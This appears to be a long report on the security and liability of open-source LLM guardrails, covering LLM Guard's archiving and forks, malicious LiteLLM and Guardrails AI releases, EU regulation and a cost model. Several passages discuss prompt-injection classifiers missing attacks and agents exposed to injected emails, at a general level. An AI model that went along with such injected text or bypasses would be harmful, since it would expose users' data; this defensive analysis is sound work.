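| Current version | about the end of 2024 | 67,300 |
| Older version | about the end of 2024 | 20,300 |
| Older version | April 2026 | about 90,000 |

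The first figure comes from the model card, the next two from Protect AI's list of models, and the last from Mixpeek's *deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection*, another company's copy of Hugging Face's data. One figure for the current version is more than three times the other, although both date from about the same time. The older version seems to have become more popular two years after LLM Guard replaced it.

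As with LiteLLM, these counts don't show how many companies rely on the software. A fall in downloads after July would not show that companies had replaced LLM Guard, since some may only have stopped building new applications with it. The Hugging Face figures also exclude copies that others distribute, such as HikmaAI's *INT8 ONNX export of protectai/deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* (2026), a smaller, faster version of the current classifier made without further training.

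### A fork that calls itself maintained

LLM Guard's licence allows anyone to copy the code and continue the project under another name, as a fork. One fork, llm-guardrails-maintained, is available on PyPI. According to PyPI's *LLM Guard Rails*, its code is in the GitHub account of a user called Nikhilsinghbora. The project's description uses "we" throughout but does not name a company or a second maintainer.

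The fork's listed changes are useful and include the two dependency fixes, repairs to three scanners, support for newer Python versions and a scanner with more than ten built-in patterns for threats to AI agents. But the list does not include a retrained prompt-injection classifier, so the fork seems to do more to fix known flaws than to keep detection up to date.

A user can't judge the fork by its name, since anyone can call a package "maintained". The fork's version numbers continue from the original's, so users could easily mistake 0.3.18 for Protect AI's next release. An attacker targeting LLM Guard's users could publish a similar-looking package. There is no evidence that this fork is malicious, but installing it gives its developer's code access to every prompt the application checks.

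Because the archived original no longer changes, a developer can review the fork by comparing the two line by line. The fork's main package file is only about 10% larger than the original's, which suggests that the comparison is manageable. The developer should also check that the package on PyPI matches the code on GitHub, then record the package file's hash in a lock file.

Users can learn little from PyPI about whether the package matches the code. The fork's developer uploaded version 0.3.18 without PyPI's short-lived publishing credentials. By contrast, the PyPI page for *any-guardrail*, a package from mozilla.ai, shows a provenance attestation that names the GitHub project and the workflow that published it. Protect AI did not use the short-lived credentials for LLM Guard's last release either, so the fork is no worse than the original by this measure. But users of the original were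 relying on the reputation of an established company, and the fork's developer does not yet have a comparable one.

The best evidence would be a record of timely fixes over a year or two, but users have to decide before that record exists. A company with enough staff could instead keep a private fork and review every change itself. Ben recommends this only for companies that must run all their security tools from code they control, and warns that an unmaintained fork is no better than the archived repository and takes more work.

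### Replacing the library

Ben advises companies to list the scanners they use before they choose a replacement. In his experience, most teams use about four, for personal data, passwords and keys, prompt injection and sometimes toxic language. Presidio can replace the personal data scanner, but a company that restores the original values in the model's answers also has to replace the table where LLM Guard stored them.

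Ben favours moving the checks to a gateway, Grepture's own product. The best argument for this is that a gateway checks everything sent through it, while a library checks only the messages that developers remember to pass to it, a step that a new feature or agent can easily skip. But a gateway is a more valuable target, as the attacks on LiteLLM showed. Ben acknowledges that gateways usually lack some of LLM Guard's less common checks, such as the one for biased answers.

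Cankurt recommends NeMo Guardrails and Guardrails AI because they are still maintained. However, Guardrails AI had a malicious release in May 2026, so maintenance alone does not make a replacement safe.

### Rebuff, Vigil and NeMo Guardrails

LLM Guard was not the first free prompt-injection detector to lose its maintainer, or even Protect AI's first.

| Project | Last known release or code change | Archived |
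|---|---|---|
| Rebuff | version 0.1.1, January 2024 | 16 May 2025 |
| Vigil | code change, 31 January 2024 | not by April 2025 |
| LLM Guard | version 0.3.16, May 2025; code change, October 2025 or later | 9 July 2026 |
| NeMo Guardrails | version 0.22.0, 22 May 2026 | no |

In October 2023 Protect AI announced that it was developing and maintaining Rebuff, a detector that combined several methods. Rebuff's last release came in January 2024, the month Protect AI bought Laiyer AI. Cankurt explains in *Rebuff* that the company moved its work on prompt injection into LLM Guard. A team that switched from Rebuff to LLM Guard when Rebuff was archived had to start looking for another product less than 14 months later.

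Each project had gone more than a year without a release when Protect AI archived it. A long gap between releases is therefore an earlier warning sign than an archive notice. Prompt-injection detectors need continued updates because attackers keep changing their methods, though a small, finished program of another kind may not need frequent ones.

A developer known as deadbits created Vigil, which is separate from Vigil Guard. According to Ecosyste.ms, deadbits described it as experimental and referred companies that needed a finished product to Robust Intelligence, deadbits's employer. By April 2025, the code had not changed for 14 months, but the project was not archived, so users had to infer from the dates that work had stopped.

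Rebuff and Vigil can compare each message with a database of known attacks. Users can add new attacks to the database, so this part of their detection can improve without the original maintainer. But someone still has to find those attacks, and adding them doesn't fix flaws in the code.

NVIDIA published six versions of NeMo Guardrails between October 2025 and May 2026, according to GitPedia's *NVIDIA-NeMo/Guardrails*. LLM Guard had no releases in that period. NeMo Guardrails 0.22.0 made LangChain, a large framework for building LLM applications, an optional dependency, so many users now have fewer outside packages to keep up to date.

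Active maintenance also creates work for users. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* warn that some companies had to rewrite their settings for version 0.22.0, and explain how to turn off its anonymous usage reporting. Frequent releases do not show that a product catches more attacks, since most of the listed changes concern speed, monitoring and connections to other products.

NVIDIA's NeMo Framework, which is used to build and train models, is a separate product from NeMo Guardrails and has its own security bulletins. A flaw in the framework does not mean that NeMo Guardrails is affected, so searching NVIDIA's security record for the full name helps users avoid confusing the two.

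### What acquisitions change

The people behind Rebuff, Vigil and LLM Guard all had a commercial product to work on, which may explain the end of these projects better than acquisitions do. Work on the free version took time away from the product that brought in money, and a good free version could also take customers from it. Vigil's development stopped without anyone buying the project. Ben does list other examples of acquisitions that were followed by cutbacks. Helicone, which makes a tool for monitoring LLM applications, stopped developing new features after its sale, and Humanloop closed its product when its team joined Anthropic.

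An acquisition can strengthen that incentive. In October 2025 Palo Alto Networks (2025) announced a version of Prisma AIRS that fully integrated Protect AI. After that, the company had little commercial reason to improve a separate free library.

Users of Portkey's open-source gateway may soon face the same question. Palo Alto Networks (2026) completed its purchase of Portkey on 29 May 2026 and described the gateway as central to its plans for AI agents. The company therefore has good reason to keep developing the technology, but not necessarily the free version.

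### The case for archiving

Palo Alto Networks can defend its treatment of LLM Guard. Users paid nothing for the library, and its licence provides the software "as is", without warranty or promise of support. The licence also lets anyone else take over the code. The law may impose duties on suppliers, but a company can't maintain every free product it acquires forever.

Archiving is also better than leaving a project open with nobody working on it, because users of an open project may report a flaw and wait months for a reply, or assume that someone is watching for new attacks. Even Ben, who works for a competitor, calls archiving "more honest than letting a repo rot silently".

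The owner could still have done more with little effort. Protect AI had advertised LLM Guard as ready for companies to use in real applications, which encouraged some of the reliance that later became a problem. The owner could have published a final release that displayed a warning at startup, corrected the description on PyPI and allowed newer dependency versions. It could also have announced an end date several months ahead, or looked for another organisation to take over the project, as happened with Presidio.

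## Who is responsible for a faulty guardrail

When Protect AI stopped maintaining LLM Guard, the software's users couldn't require anyone to take over, because the licence promised them no support. New European Union rules give some software suppliers duties that no licence can remove, but they partly exempt free software, which includes many guardrails.

### Who could be responsible

Users can fairly ask little more of volunteer maintainers than a warning like the one from Vigil's developer, who called the project experimental. Volunteers know the code and can usually fix it fastest, and publishing a security tool invites people to rely on it. But volunteers earn nothing from their users, rarely know who those users are and can't judge how much a failure would harm them. If volunteers had to pay for the damage, many would stop publishing.

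The case for holding companies responsible for the open-source code they publish is stronger. The free version attracts customers to a paid one, and the company decides how to advertise the free version. The company can reply that free users can inspect and change the code, and that it might publish nothing if its duties were too heavy. That reply is less convincing for security fixes, which the company normally has to make for its paid version anyway.

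A company that acquires a project also gets the accounts that can publish new releases, so only the new owner can warn people through the package they already use. However, if buyers had to maintain every free project indefinitely, they might avoid acquiring the companies behind these projects, and more projects would end up with no owner. This is a good argument against requiring permanent maintenance, but buyers could still have a duty to give notice and publish a last release with a warning.

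The business that deploys a guardrail chooses it, decides what data to send through it and earns money from the result. Its customers may never have heard of the guardrail. But a small firm can't inspect every package it installs, and Guardrails AI alone has 55 dependencies. It is reasonable to expect the firm to notice that a project has had no release for a year, but much less reasonable to expect it to recognise malware uploaded an hour earlier.

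Package registries can protect all their users at once, as PyPI did when it quarantined LiteLLM in March. But PyPI distributes packages for free, can't review them all and can't repair other people's code. If it were liable for faulty packages, it would probably have to turn away unknown developers.

Governments could pay for maintenance that benefits everyone but that no single user has enough reason to fund. They can also set rules for suppliers who would otherwise ignore the problem. But governments are often slow, and no rule can make a maintainer who has disappeared fix a flaw.

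The business that sells or runs the application should usually be the first to answer to the customer for a faulty guardrail, because it knows what the guardrail protects and can limit the harm if the guardrail fails. Paid suppliers should then answer to that business. EU law broadly divides responsibility this way.

### What a free licence disclaims

LLM Guard, Presidio and most of LiteLLM use the MIT licence, while Guardrails AI and NeMo Guardrails use the Apache 2.0 licence. Both licences let anyone use, change and redistribute the code, and provide it "as is".

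The MIT licence disclaims all warranties, including any implied promise that the software is of ordinary commercial quality or suits a particular purpose. A company therefore can't argue that the licence implied that a guardrail would catch attacks. The licence also excludes the authors' liability for damages.

The Apache licence is more detailed and makes users responsible for deciding whether the software suits them. It excludes liability except where the law requires otherwise, such as for deliberate or grossly negligent acts. A company that redistributes the software may sell a warranty, but only on its own behalf, so the warranty does not bind the original developers.

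These disclaimers apply between the publisher and the people who use the software under the licence. A shopper whose data leaks from a shop's chatbot never accepted the guardrail's licence and so waived no rights under it, but still needs a legal basis for a claim against the guardrail's developer. A licence also can't cancel promises in a separate support contract or duties that legislation places on a supplier.

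### Manufacturers and stewards under the Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), known as the Cyber Resilience Act, sets security rules for hardware and software on the EU market. Its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, and its main duties start on 11 December 2027.

Most duties under the Act fall on the manufacturer, meaning whoever develops a product, or has it developed, and markets it under their own name. The Act can cover a free product, but only if the manufacturer supplies it in the course of a commercial activity. Signs of such activity include charging more for support than it costs to provide, or using the free software to sell other services. The Act covers a free component meant for other companies' products only if its original manufacturer makes money from it.

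According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), the European Commission adopted guidance on these questions on 27 July 2026. The guidance is not legally binding. Open Source For You reports that the guidance treats offering a paid enterprise edition as commercial activity. LiteLLM sells an enterprise plan, so the company is probably a manufacturer, at least of the paid edition. LLM Guard is a harder case, because Protect AI gave the library away while planning a commercial version.

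The Act has lighter rules for open-source software stewards. These are organisations, such as some foundations, that give sustained support to free software intended for commercial use but are not its manufacturer. A steward must have a written security policy, cooperate with the authorities and report some attacks, but the authorities can't fine it. An individual volunteer can't be a steward, because the definition covers only legal persons such as companies and foundations. Data Privacy Stack, the organisation that took over Presidio, might qualify, depending on its legal form. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy lists steward status among the industry concerns that the guidance did not resolve.

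People who only contribute code to someone else's free project have no duties under the Act. A registry does not become a supplier just by hosting packages, so PyPI is probably outside the Act.

### The duty to check components

From December 2027, a manufacturer must take care that outside components, including free ones, do not weaken its product's security. The Act suggests checking a component's history of security updates, searching public databases for known flaws or running extra tests. These checks can give different results. In May 2026, for example, depscope still rated LLM Guard safe, although LLM Guard had not had a release for a year.

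A manufacturer that finds a flaw in a component must report it to the maintainer, fix it in its own product and share any fix it writes. An archived project can't accept reports or fixes, but the manufacturer must still fix its own product. In practice, a company that builds an archived guardrail into its product has to maintain the guardrail itself.

Manufacturers must also handle vulnerabilities for at least five years, unless customers will probably use the product for less time. They have to state when support will end at the time they sell the product and, where feasible, display a notice when it does. LLM Guard went from first release to archiving in less than three years. If a company marketed a similar guardrail commercially after December 2027, archiving it that early would normally break the rules.

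The Act also requires manufacturers to provide a contact point where users can reach them directly and report flaws. This might have helped X41, whose urgent message to LiteLLM bounced.

### Reporting duties since September 2026

A manufacturer must now report any vulnerability in its product that it knows attackers are exploiting. It has 24 hours to send an early warning to the national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. It must send a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. These duties also cover products already on the market (Jones Day, 2026).

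The same 24-hour and 72-hour limits apply to severe incidents, including those that put malicious code into a product or its users' systems. LiteLLM's malicious release of 21 October 2026 fits that description and came less than six weeks after the duty began. If LiteLLM counts as a manufacturer, it had to warn the authorities within a day of learning about the attack, and it also had to tell affected users. The company disclosed the attack publicly, but outsiders can't easily tell whether it warned the authorities.

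The time limit starts when the manufacturer becomes aware of the problem. According to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026), the Commission considers a manufacturer aware once an initial assessment has reached a reasonable degree of certainty. ENISA's reporting platform does not yet record when a manufacturer became aware of an exploited flaw, so companies need to keep their own evidence.

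Security companies often first see attacks on LiteLLM through decoy servers. The Act defines an exploited vulnerability as one that an attacker has used "without permission of the system owner". It is unclear whether an attack on a decoy counts, since the decoy's owner wants attackers to try. A sensible manufacturer would treat such an attack as a reason to look immediately for other attacks.

Small enterprises can't be fined for missing the 24-hour deadline. Filing a report does not by itself make a company more liable, which removes one reason to stay silent.

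The EU has amended the Act once, through a 2025 regulation on health data (Council of the EU, 2026), but the amendment matters little for guardrails. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* describes a proposed further change, which would create a single place to report cyber incidents under several laws. The proposal is part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The Council postponed a vote on the package planned for 29 June 2026 because of disagreements, according to Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

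### Liability for defective products

The Cyber Resilience Act sets obligations for suppliers, while the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), covers compensation for people harmed by defective products. It applies to products that suppliers first market after 8 December 2026. The EU corrected this date in May 2026, and some summaries still give it as a day later. According to Product Law Perspective (2026), older products stay under the previous rules unless a later substantial change or update brings them under the new ones.

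The directive treats software as a product, including software that customers use online as a service, according to the introductory text that Lexaris reproduces. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. In complex cases, a court can presume part of what the person would otherwise have to prove.

Free software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt. But a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable if the component makes the product defective. Suppose a health chatbot uses a volunteer's output filter, the filter misses dangerous advice about a medicine, and a patient is injured. The patient could claim against the chatbot's manufacturer but not the volunteer.

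One provision that seems especially relevant to guardrails covers products whose "very purpose is to prevent damage". A court must take into account any failure of such a product to fulfil that purpose. A missed detection is not automatically a defect, because the court must also consider how much safety people are entitled to expect, and nobody can reasonably expect a classifier to be perfect. A supplier that published its miss rate and advised extra protection would be in a better position than one that promised to stop all attacks.

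If a defect comes from missing security updates that the manufacturer could have supplied, the manufacturer also can't escape liability by showing that the product was safe when sold. Its liability isn't reduced if a hacker contributed to the damage. Contracts can't limit an injured person's rights under the directive, so an "as is" clause would not protect the chatbot's manufacturer from the patient's claim.

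Small suppliers get some protection, because a larger company that builds a small firm's software into its product can agree by contract not to recover the compensation from that firm. The injured person can still claim against either company.

### The AI Act and its new timetable

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to be accurate, robust and secure against attack. The duty falls on the provider of the whole system. A shop's customer-service chatbot is not normally high-risk.

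The EU has postponed these requirements. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those built into other products, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley. It is separate from the wider Digital Omnibus that the Council was still debating.

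If a high-risk system meets the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements and its manufacturer documents this, it also meets the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement. It must still meet the AI Act's requirements on accuracy and robustness. This difference could matter for guardrails because a classifier's high miss rate may be a problem of accuracy or robustness, while a flaw that lets an attacker read the database is clearly a security problem.

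The new regulation also bans some AI systems that can produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. A provider whose system could foreseeably produce such material needs adequate safeguards, and the regulation lists "runtime prompt guardrails" as one option. Providers must account for foreseeable attempts to bypass the safeguards and respond when they learn of misuse. A provider that ignored a reliable bypass in such a system could break the law, even if the bypass had no CVE.

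### The United States

The United States has no general equivalent of the Cyber Resilience Act. Civilian federal agencies must meet the patch deadlines in CISA's catalogue, but the supplier of the faulty software and its private customers do not have to. Some industries have their own security rules, and state laws require companies to tell people about certain data breaches.

Most other duties come from contracts. A bank can require its chatbot supplier to install critical fixes within 14 days and to pay for any breach that follows a delay. Such terms can be more precise than legislation, and the bank can enforce them without waiting for a regulator. But a small company that downloads a free guardrail has no contract with the maintainer beyond the licence, and it has too little bargaining power to get better terms from a large gateway supplier.

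Voluntary commitments cover some of the remaining gap. In 2024 CISA launched a Secure by Design pledge, in which software companies promised to make progress on measures such as publicly reporting flaws in their products and helping customers install patches. The pledge is not legally binding, so it mostly influences companies that care about their reputation with security-conscious buyers.

### A chatbot with an archived guardrail

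Suppose a European company sells a customer-service chatbot to an online shop in early 2028. The chatbot uses a free guardrail, archived two years earlier, to remove personal data. An attacker exploits a published flaw in the guardrail and copies the conversations of 50,000 customers.

The shop has the first duty to those customers under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, because it decides why and how to use their data. It must report the leak to the data-protection authority within 72 hours, unless the leak is unlikely to put people at risk. It must also tell the customers if the risk to them is high.

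The customers may be able to claim compensation from the shop. In the leading case, which Mondaq describes, hackers stole data about more than six million people from Bulgaria's tax agency. The EU's highest court ruled in December 2023 that fear of future misuse can count as damage. It also ruled that a leak alone does not prove that security was inadequate, but that the organisation holding the data must prove that it was adequate. A shop would find that difficult if its chatbot relied on software with a published, unfixed flaw.

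The amount the shop would owe is less clear. Arpali (2026), in *Judicial Uncertainties and Current Issues in the Compensation of Non Material Damages*, stresses that breaking the GDPR does not automatically entitle anyone to compensation. But Clyde & Co's *Loss of control over personal data* (2025) reports that the threshold for claims in Germany appears to be falling. Even awards of €100 each would total €5 million for 50,000 customers.

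**The chatbot company** must tell the shop about the leak without undue delay, because it handles the data on the shop's behalf. It may also owe customers compensation if it broke its own duties under the GDPR. The shop can try to recover its losses from the company, depending on their contract.

The Cyber Resilience Act might add duties. If the chatbot is a product under the Act, the company had to check the guardrail before using it, fix the known flaw and report the attack within 24 hours of learning of it. An archived project with a published flaw would fail almost any reasonable check.

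But the Act may not apply to a chatbot that runs entirely on the company's servers. It covers online processing that a product needs to function, such as the server behind the company's own mobile app. A separate directive, NIS2, covers cloud services from medium-sized and large companies. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns that the two laws may overlap for some cloud services, and the Commission's guidance did not resolve this. A company could therefore have different legal duties for the same chatbot depending on whether customers use it through an app or a web page.

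**The guardrail's former owner** probably owes the customers nothing if it never made money from the project. If it used the free version to sell a paid one, it may count as a manufacturer. Even then, the five-year support rule would probably not apply, because the owner archived the guardrail before the Act's main duties began. The chatbot company accepted the licence's disclaimer, so it would have little chance of recovering its losses from the owner.

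The Product Liability Directive would probably not help the customers either. It covers injury, damaged property and the destruction or corruption of data that people don't use for professional purposes, but the attacker only copied the data. The IAPP (2024), a professional association for privacy specialists, also says the directive doesn't cover data breaches under the GDPR. The shop can't claim under the directive because only natural persons can. A customer who developed a medically recognised psychological illness after the leak might have an argument, but the courts would have to settle it.

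The answer would be less certain if the guardrail had no code flaw but failed to recognise a name or a prompt injection. The GDPR duties would stay much the same. But the Cyber Resilience Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness that "can be exploited by a cyber threat", which could include a reliable bypass. A name missed with no attacker involved fits the definition less well. If every bypass counted, suppliers of classifiers might have to report attacks constantly, so regulators will probably need to limit which ones count.

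If the leak happened in December 2026 instead, the GDPR would apply, and the duty to report the exploited flaw might too. The Act would not yet require the chatbot company to check the guardrail.

### What security certifications establish

Companies often rely on certifications because they can't inspect a supplier themselves. In March 2026, LiteLLM said on its enterprise page that it had SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001 certification, according to TechInformed.

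In a SOC 2 report, an independent auditor gives an opinion on a company's security controls, such as who can access its systems. A Type 1 report covers the design of those controls on one date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over several months. An ISO 27001 certificate shows that a company has an organised system for managing security risks. Neither a SOC 2 report nor an ISO 27001 certificate means that an auditor has searched the software for flaws or checked each release for malware.

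Two days after the malicious releases, Apostol reported in *Delve Provided Certifications for LiteLLM Before Malware Breach* that LiteLLM had obtained its certifications with help from Delve, a start-up that prepares companies for audits. An anonymous post had already accused Delve of producing fake reports. Delve denied this on 20 March and said that independent, licensed auditors issue the final reports. It later offered its customers free new audits.

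None of this shows that LiteLLM's certificates were false, or that weak audits led to the attack. The attackers got in through Trivy, which many companies with sound audits probably ran too. A thorough auditor might have questioned why LiteLLM's build tools shared an environment with its publishing credentials, but a SOC 2 audit does not necessarily examine a build system that closely.

On 30 March, LiteLLM announced that it would seek both certifications again. In *LiteLLM + Vanta*, Dholakia said the company would work with Vanta, a competitor of Delve, and find independent auditors. LiteLLM's *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available* later announced the first result. The new report is more useful than a badge on a website because customers can read which controls the auditor tested and what exceptions it found. But the report describes the past, so it could not have warned customers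 that LiteLLM would relax its rule for approving releases in the week of the October attack.

From December 2027, products covered by the Cyber Resilience Act will need a CE mark, with which the manufacturer declares that they meet EU requirements. For most products, manufacturers can assess this themselves. Stricter procedures apply to certain security products, such as intrusion detection systems, and it is unclear whether a prompt-injection classifier belongs in that group. The Commission can also create voluntary security checks for free software, and the software's users could pay for these checks.

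### Who pays for maintenance

Imposing duties on manufacturers does not fund projects that have no manufacturer. In *European Tech Sovereignty, accompanied by an EU Open Source Strategy*, published in June 2026, the European Commission plans to list critical software dependencies, support them through an Open Source Maintenance Instrument, and measure what share of them receives help.

It is unclear whether any guardrail will be on that list. LiteLLM is popular enough to be a plausible candidate, but a company already sells a paid edition of it. LLM Guard needed the money more, but it has far fewer downloads and would be hard to call critical.

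Other funders have concentrated on software used by many programs. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency pays for work on basic open-source components. Alpha-Omega, a project backed by large technology companies, has paid for security staff at the Python Software Foundation, which runs PyPI. Guardrail users benefit indirectly when PyPI removes malware faster, but these grants do not fund the retraining of prompt-injection classifiers.

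The main guardrail projects depend mostly on companies that fund them for their own reasons. NVIDIA employs people to work on NeMo Guardrails, Microsoft engineers built Presidio, and LiteLLM has income from its enterprise plan. Company funding can exceed a public grant, but it can end as soon as the company's priorities change, as happened with LLM Guard.

The Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to share the fixes they write for free components, which may give maintainers some unpaid help. A maintainer still has to review each fix and publish a release. Public money might therefore do the most good by paying someone to do that work for a few widely used guardrails and to test them regularly against new attacks.

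## The cases compared: what a guardrail adds to the attack surface

A guardrail is worth maintaining only if it prevents more harm than it causes. In the seven cases, attackers needed very different kinds of access, and repairs took from hours to months, if they came at all. Guardrails AI has two rows because its code flaws and its malicious release had little in common.

| Case | Kind of failure | Place in the request path | Access an attacker needed | Evidence of exploitation | Time to repair | Found by |
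|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM releases, March 2026 | Malicious release | Gateway or library | Stolen publishing credential | Malware ran on users' machines; victims uncounted | 2 hours 32 minutes to quarantine | FutureSearch |
| LiteLLM database flaw | Programming mistake | Gateway's login check | Network access | Attempts seen; no confirmed theft | Unpublished | Bug bounty report |
| LiteLLM guardrail tester | Programming mistake | Gateway's management functions | Administrator's credential | Probes on decoys | 68 days from discovery to stable fix | X41 and Obsidian |
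| Guardrails AI code flaws | Programming mistakes | Library in the application | A victim who loads a file or installs a validator | None reported | 71 days from first contact for one flaw; no confirmed fix for another | JFrog and HiddenLayer (two of the three) |
| Guardrails AI release, May 2026 | Malicious release | Library in the application | Stolen employee token | Malware published; victims uncounted | About 2 hours to quarantine | Security researchers |
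| Prompt-injection classifiers | Missed detection | Before the model and on tool results | A way to get text to the model | Misses measured in tests | No complete repair | Academic and commercial researchers |
| Presidio | Missed detection | Before the model | None | Misses measured in tests | No complete repair | Researchers; Microsoft also warns of misses |
| LLM Guard | End of maintenance | Library, before and after the model | Depends on the unfixed flaw | None reported | No further updates | Owner's notice |

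The evidence of real attacks is strongest for LiteLLM and the malicious releases, but missed detections may also cause harm that is harder to notice. A break-in often leaves malware, strange log entries or a large bill, while a prompt injection that a classifier scored as harmless looks like ordinary traffic. People may never notice a name that Presidio missed.

The March releases and the database flaw are also weak evidence about the risks of filtering itself, because a company that needs a gateway to route its requests would face the same risks even if it filtered nothing. For that company, a guardrail adds only its own risks, such as the weak tester.

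### Ordinary server risks and guardrail risks

Most of these failures could have happened to any server. SQL injection, stolen publishing credentials, abandoned code and default passwords are common problems. *Off Guard*, a Wiz study (Shriki, 2026), reports that 9.6% of 3,074 LiteLLM gateways on the public internet accepted the example master key or required no login.

Other risks arise because a guardrail has to read hostile text to judge it, as email filters and antivirus programs do. Every parser, pattern and model inside the guardrail receives input that an attacker may have written to break it, and the operator can't refuse all unusual input. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026), an analysis from the security company VulnCheck, found that attackers seemed to exploit flaws in security tools faster than flaws in most other software. Garrity thinks this is probably because companies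 install these tools widely and give them a lot of access.

Many guardrails also run rules that their users write. LiteLLM's tester and Guardrails AI's specification files and install scripts all ran code that an administrator or developer might have regarded as just settings. Website software has a similar weakness. According to Garrity, content management systems accounted for a third of the flaws newly found to be under attack in the first half of 2026, and many of those were in WordPress plug-ins. A guardrail that offers only fixed options avoids the problem, but can't enforce a company's more unusual rules.

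The most distinctive risk is that other parts of the application rely on the guardrail's decisions. When a guardrail wrongly approves a message, the application carries on as normal, whereas a database failure usually shows users an error. A company may also take more risks because it has a guardrail. For example, it might let an agent read outside emails only because a classifier checks them. If attackers send 100 injected emails a year and the classifier catches 70, the agent reads the other 30. Without the classifier, the company would not have given the agent access to email, and it would have read none of them.

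### Whether guardrails are unusually insecure

LiteLLM's record is the best argument that guardrail software is less secure than other software. Garrity counted 1.4 newly exploited flaws for every 100 that appeared in the CVE catalogue in the first half of 2026. CISA has listed at least three LiteLLM flaws as exploited. At Garrity's ratio, a project with three exploited flaws would have about 200 published ones, but LiteLLM appears to have far fewer.

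But LiteLLM's popularity could explain much of this, and it also distorts comparisons with other gateways. Shriki reports that LiteLLM is present in about a third of cloud environments, according to Wiz's data.

The number of published flaws also depends on how hard people look. After the March attack, LiteLLM hired Veria Labs to audit the gateway and started a bug bounty programme for supply-chain problems and ways into the gateway without a login. Both measures lengthen the list of published flaws while making the software safer. AI has also made flaws easier to look for, and Wiz's researchers used Claude Code to examine LiteLLM's source. The count also depends on what is considered a flaw. Shriki describes how someone with a valid login can obtain cloud credentials, but this method has no CVE because LiteLLM doesn't consider it a vulnerability.

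Vulnerability counts have risen sharply for software of all kinds. Cisco Talos' *Patch, track, repeat* gives 48,196 CVEs for 2025. The Next Web's *AI is finding twice as many software flaws. Almost none get exploited* (2026) reports that the US vulnerability database recorded 45,207 flaws between January and 27 July 2026, a pace that would roughly double the 2025 total by the end of the year. A guardrail project whose count doubled in 2026 would therefore only match the general increase.

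Part of the increase comes from changes in record-keeping. CIS's *Security Stagflation* (2026) cites FIRST, an association of incident-response teams, which attributes the rise to AI-assisted discovery, a 449% increase in GitHub's advisories and VulnCheck's work through a backlog of flaws without identifiers. The average recorded flaw also seems to have become less serious. Trend Micro's *Making sense of the vulnpocalypse* (2026) reports that the share rated critical has roughly halved. Garrity found that published flaws rose by 45% from one half-year to the next, while newly exploited flaws rose by 10%.

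A fair test would compare the rate of break-ins, such as break-ins per 1,000 installations a year, for guardrails with the rate for databases or mail servers that hold equally valuable secrets. Calculating the guardrail rate would require the number of installations, how long each one ran a vulnerable version and how many of them attackers broke into. Downloads can't replace the number of installations, for the same reasons they were a poor count of victims in March.

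Shriki's finding that 9.6% of 3,074 gateways were open is the closest published figure because it has a known denominator. However, it doesn't measure how many attackers got in, and it leaves out gateways that aren't on the public internet. Lists of exploited flaws are also incomplete. VulnCheck's decoys recorded attacks on 61 of the flaws newly exploited in the first half of 2026, and CISA had listed only 12 of those 61.

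Attackers actively look for flaws in gateways, where a successful attack can do severe damage, but the available evidence doesn't show that guardrails have more flaws than comparable software.

### A simple cost model

Let λ (lambda) be the number of attacks a year that would succeed without the guardrail, d the share of them that it stops, and H the average loss from each. The guardrail then prevents losses of λdH a year. Let q be the chance that an attacker compromises the guardrail in a given year, and C the loss if that happens. The expected yearly cost of a compromise is qC, so the guardrail pays for itself if:

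λdH > qC

Suppose, with invented figures, that a company would suffer 20 successful attacks a year without its guardrail, at $5,000 each, and that the guardrail stops 60% of them. The guardrail has a 2% chance of being compromised each year, which would cost $2 million.

- Losses prevented: 20 × 0.6 × $5,000 = $60,000
- Expected cost of a compromise: 0.02 × $2,000,000 = $40,000

The guardrail is worth $20,000 a year, but that gain disappears if the chance of compromise is 3% instead of 2%, or if the guardrail stops 40% of attacks instead of 60%. Several detectors in Liu's tests varied by far more than 20 percentage points from one benchmark to another, so a company that hasn't tested a classifier on its own data can't tell whether it saves more than it costs.

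Suppose the company moves the guardrail to a separate container with no provider keys, which cuts the loss from a compromise to $200,000. The expected cost falls to 0.02 × $200,000 = $4,000, and the yearly gain rises to $56,000. The guardrail would still pay for itself if it stopped only 5% of attacks. In this example, isolation is worth $36,000 a year, more than the $20,000 the company would gain by raising the share of attacks stopped from 60% to 80%.

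The model leaves out false alarms. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of a million harmless requests produces 10,000 of them. If each costs $2 in staff time or lost business, they cancel the $20,000 gain in the first example. The model also leaves out the price of the software, the time it adds to each request and the work of updating it.

It leaves out ordinary faults, too. In September 2026 a bug in LiteLLM repeatedly brought down one customer's gateways, according to the company's incident report. As a precaution against leaking secrets, a developer had passed records of failed requests through a function that hides credentials. When two other systems failed, the copies this function made used up the servers' memory.

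The quantities in the model also affect one another. Attackers learn to evade a popular classifier, so d can fall over time. An attacker who controls the guardrail can switch it off, which reduces d to zero while the company is losing C. An average can hide a loss that would bankrupt a small firm. The company's own losses also don't include all the harm to its customers.

The hardest numbers to find are q and C. Martin reported five days after LiteLLM's October release that no affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach linked to it, so there were no published losses to estimate C from. A company can still use the model to see which uncertainty matters most and compare two ways of running the same guardrail.

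### Separate processes and fewer credentials

Running a guardrail in a separate process under its own limited account would have reduced the damage in more of these cases than any other measure. Code that escaped LiteLLM's tester would have found no provider keys. A harmful specification file or validator for Guardrails AI could not have read the application's passwords. The same arrangement limits what an attacker can do with an unfixed flaw in LLM Guard. It would have helped much less against the database flaw, because a gateway needs access to its database.

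Isolating a guardrail from the application slows each message a little and adds a service that someone has to maintain and protect with a login or a firewall. Presidio's containers have no login of their own, so a careless operator who moves Presidio out of the application could also expose it to strangers.

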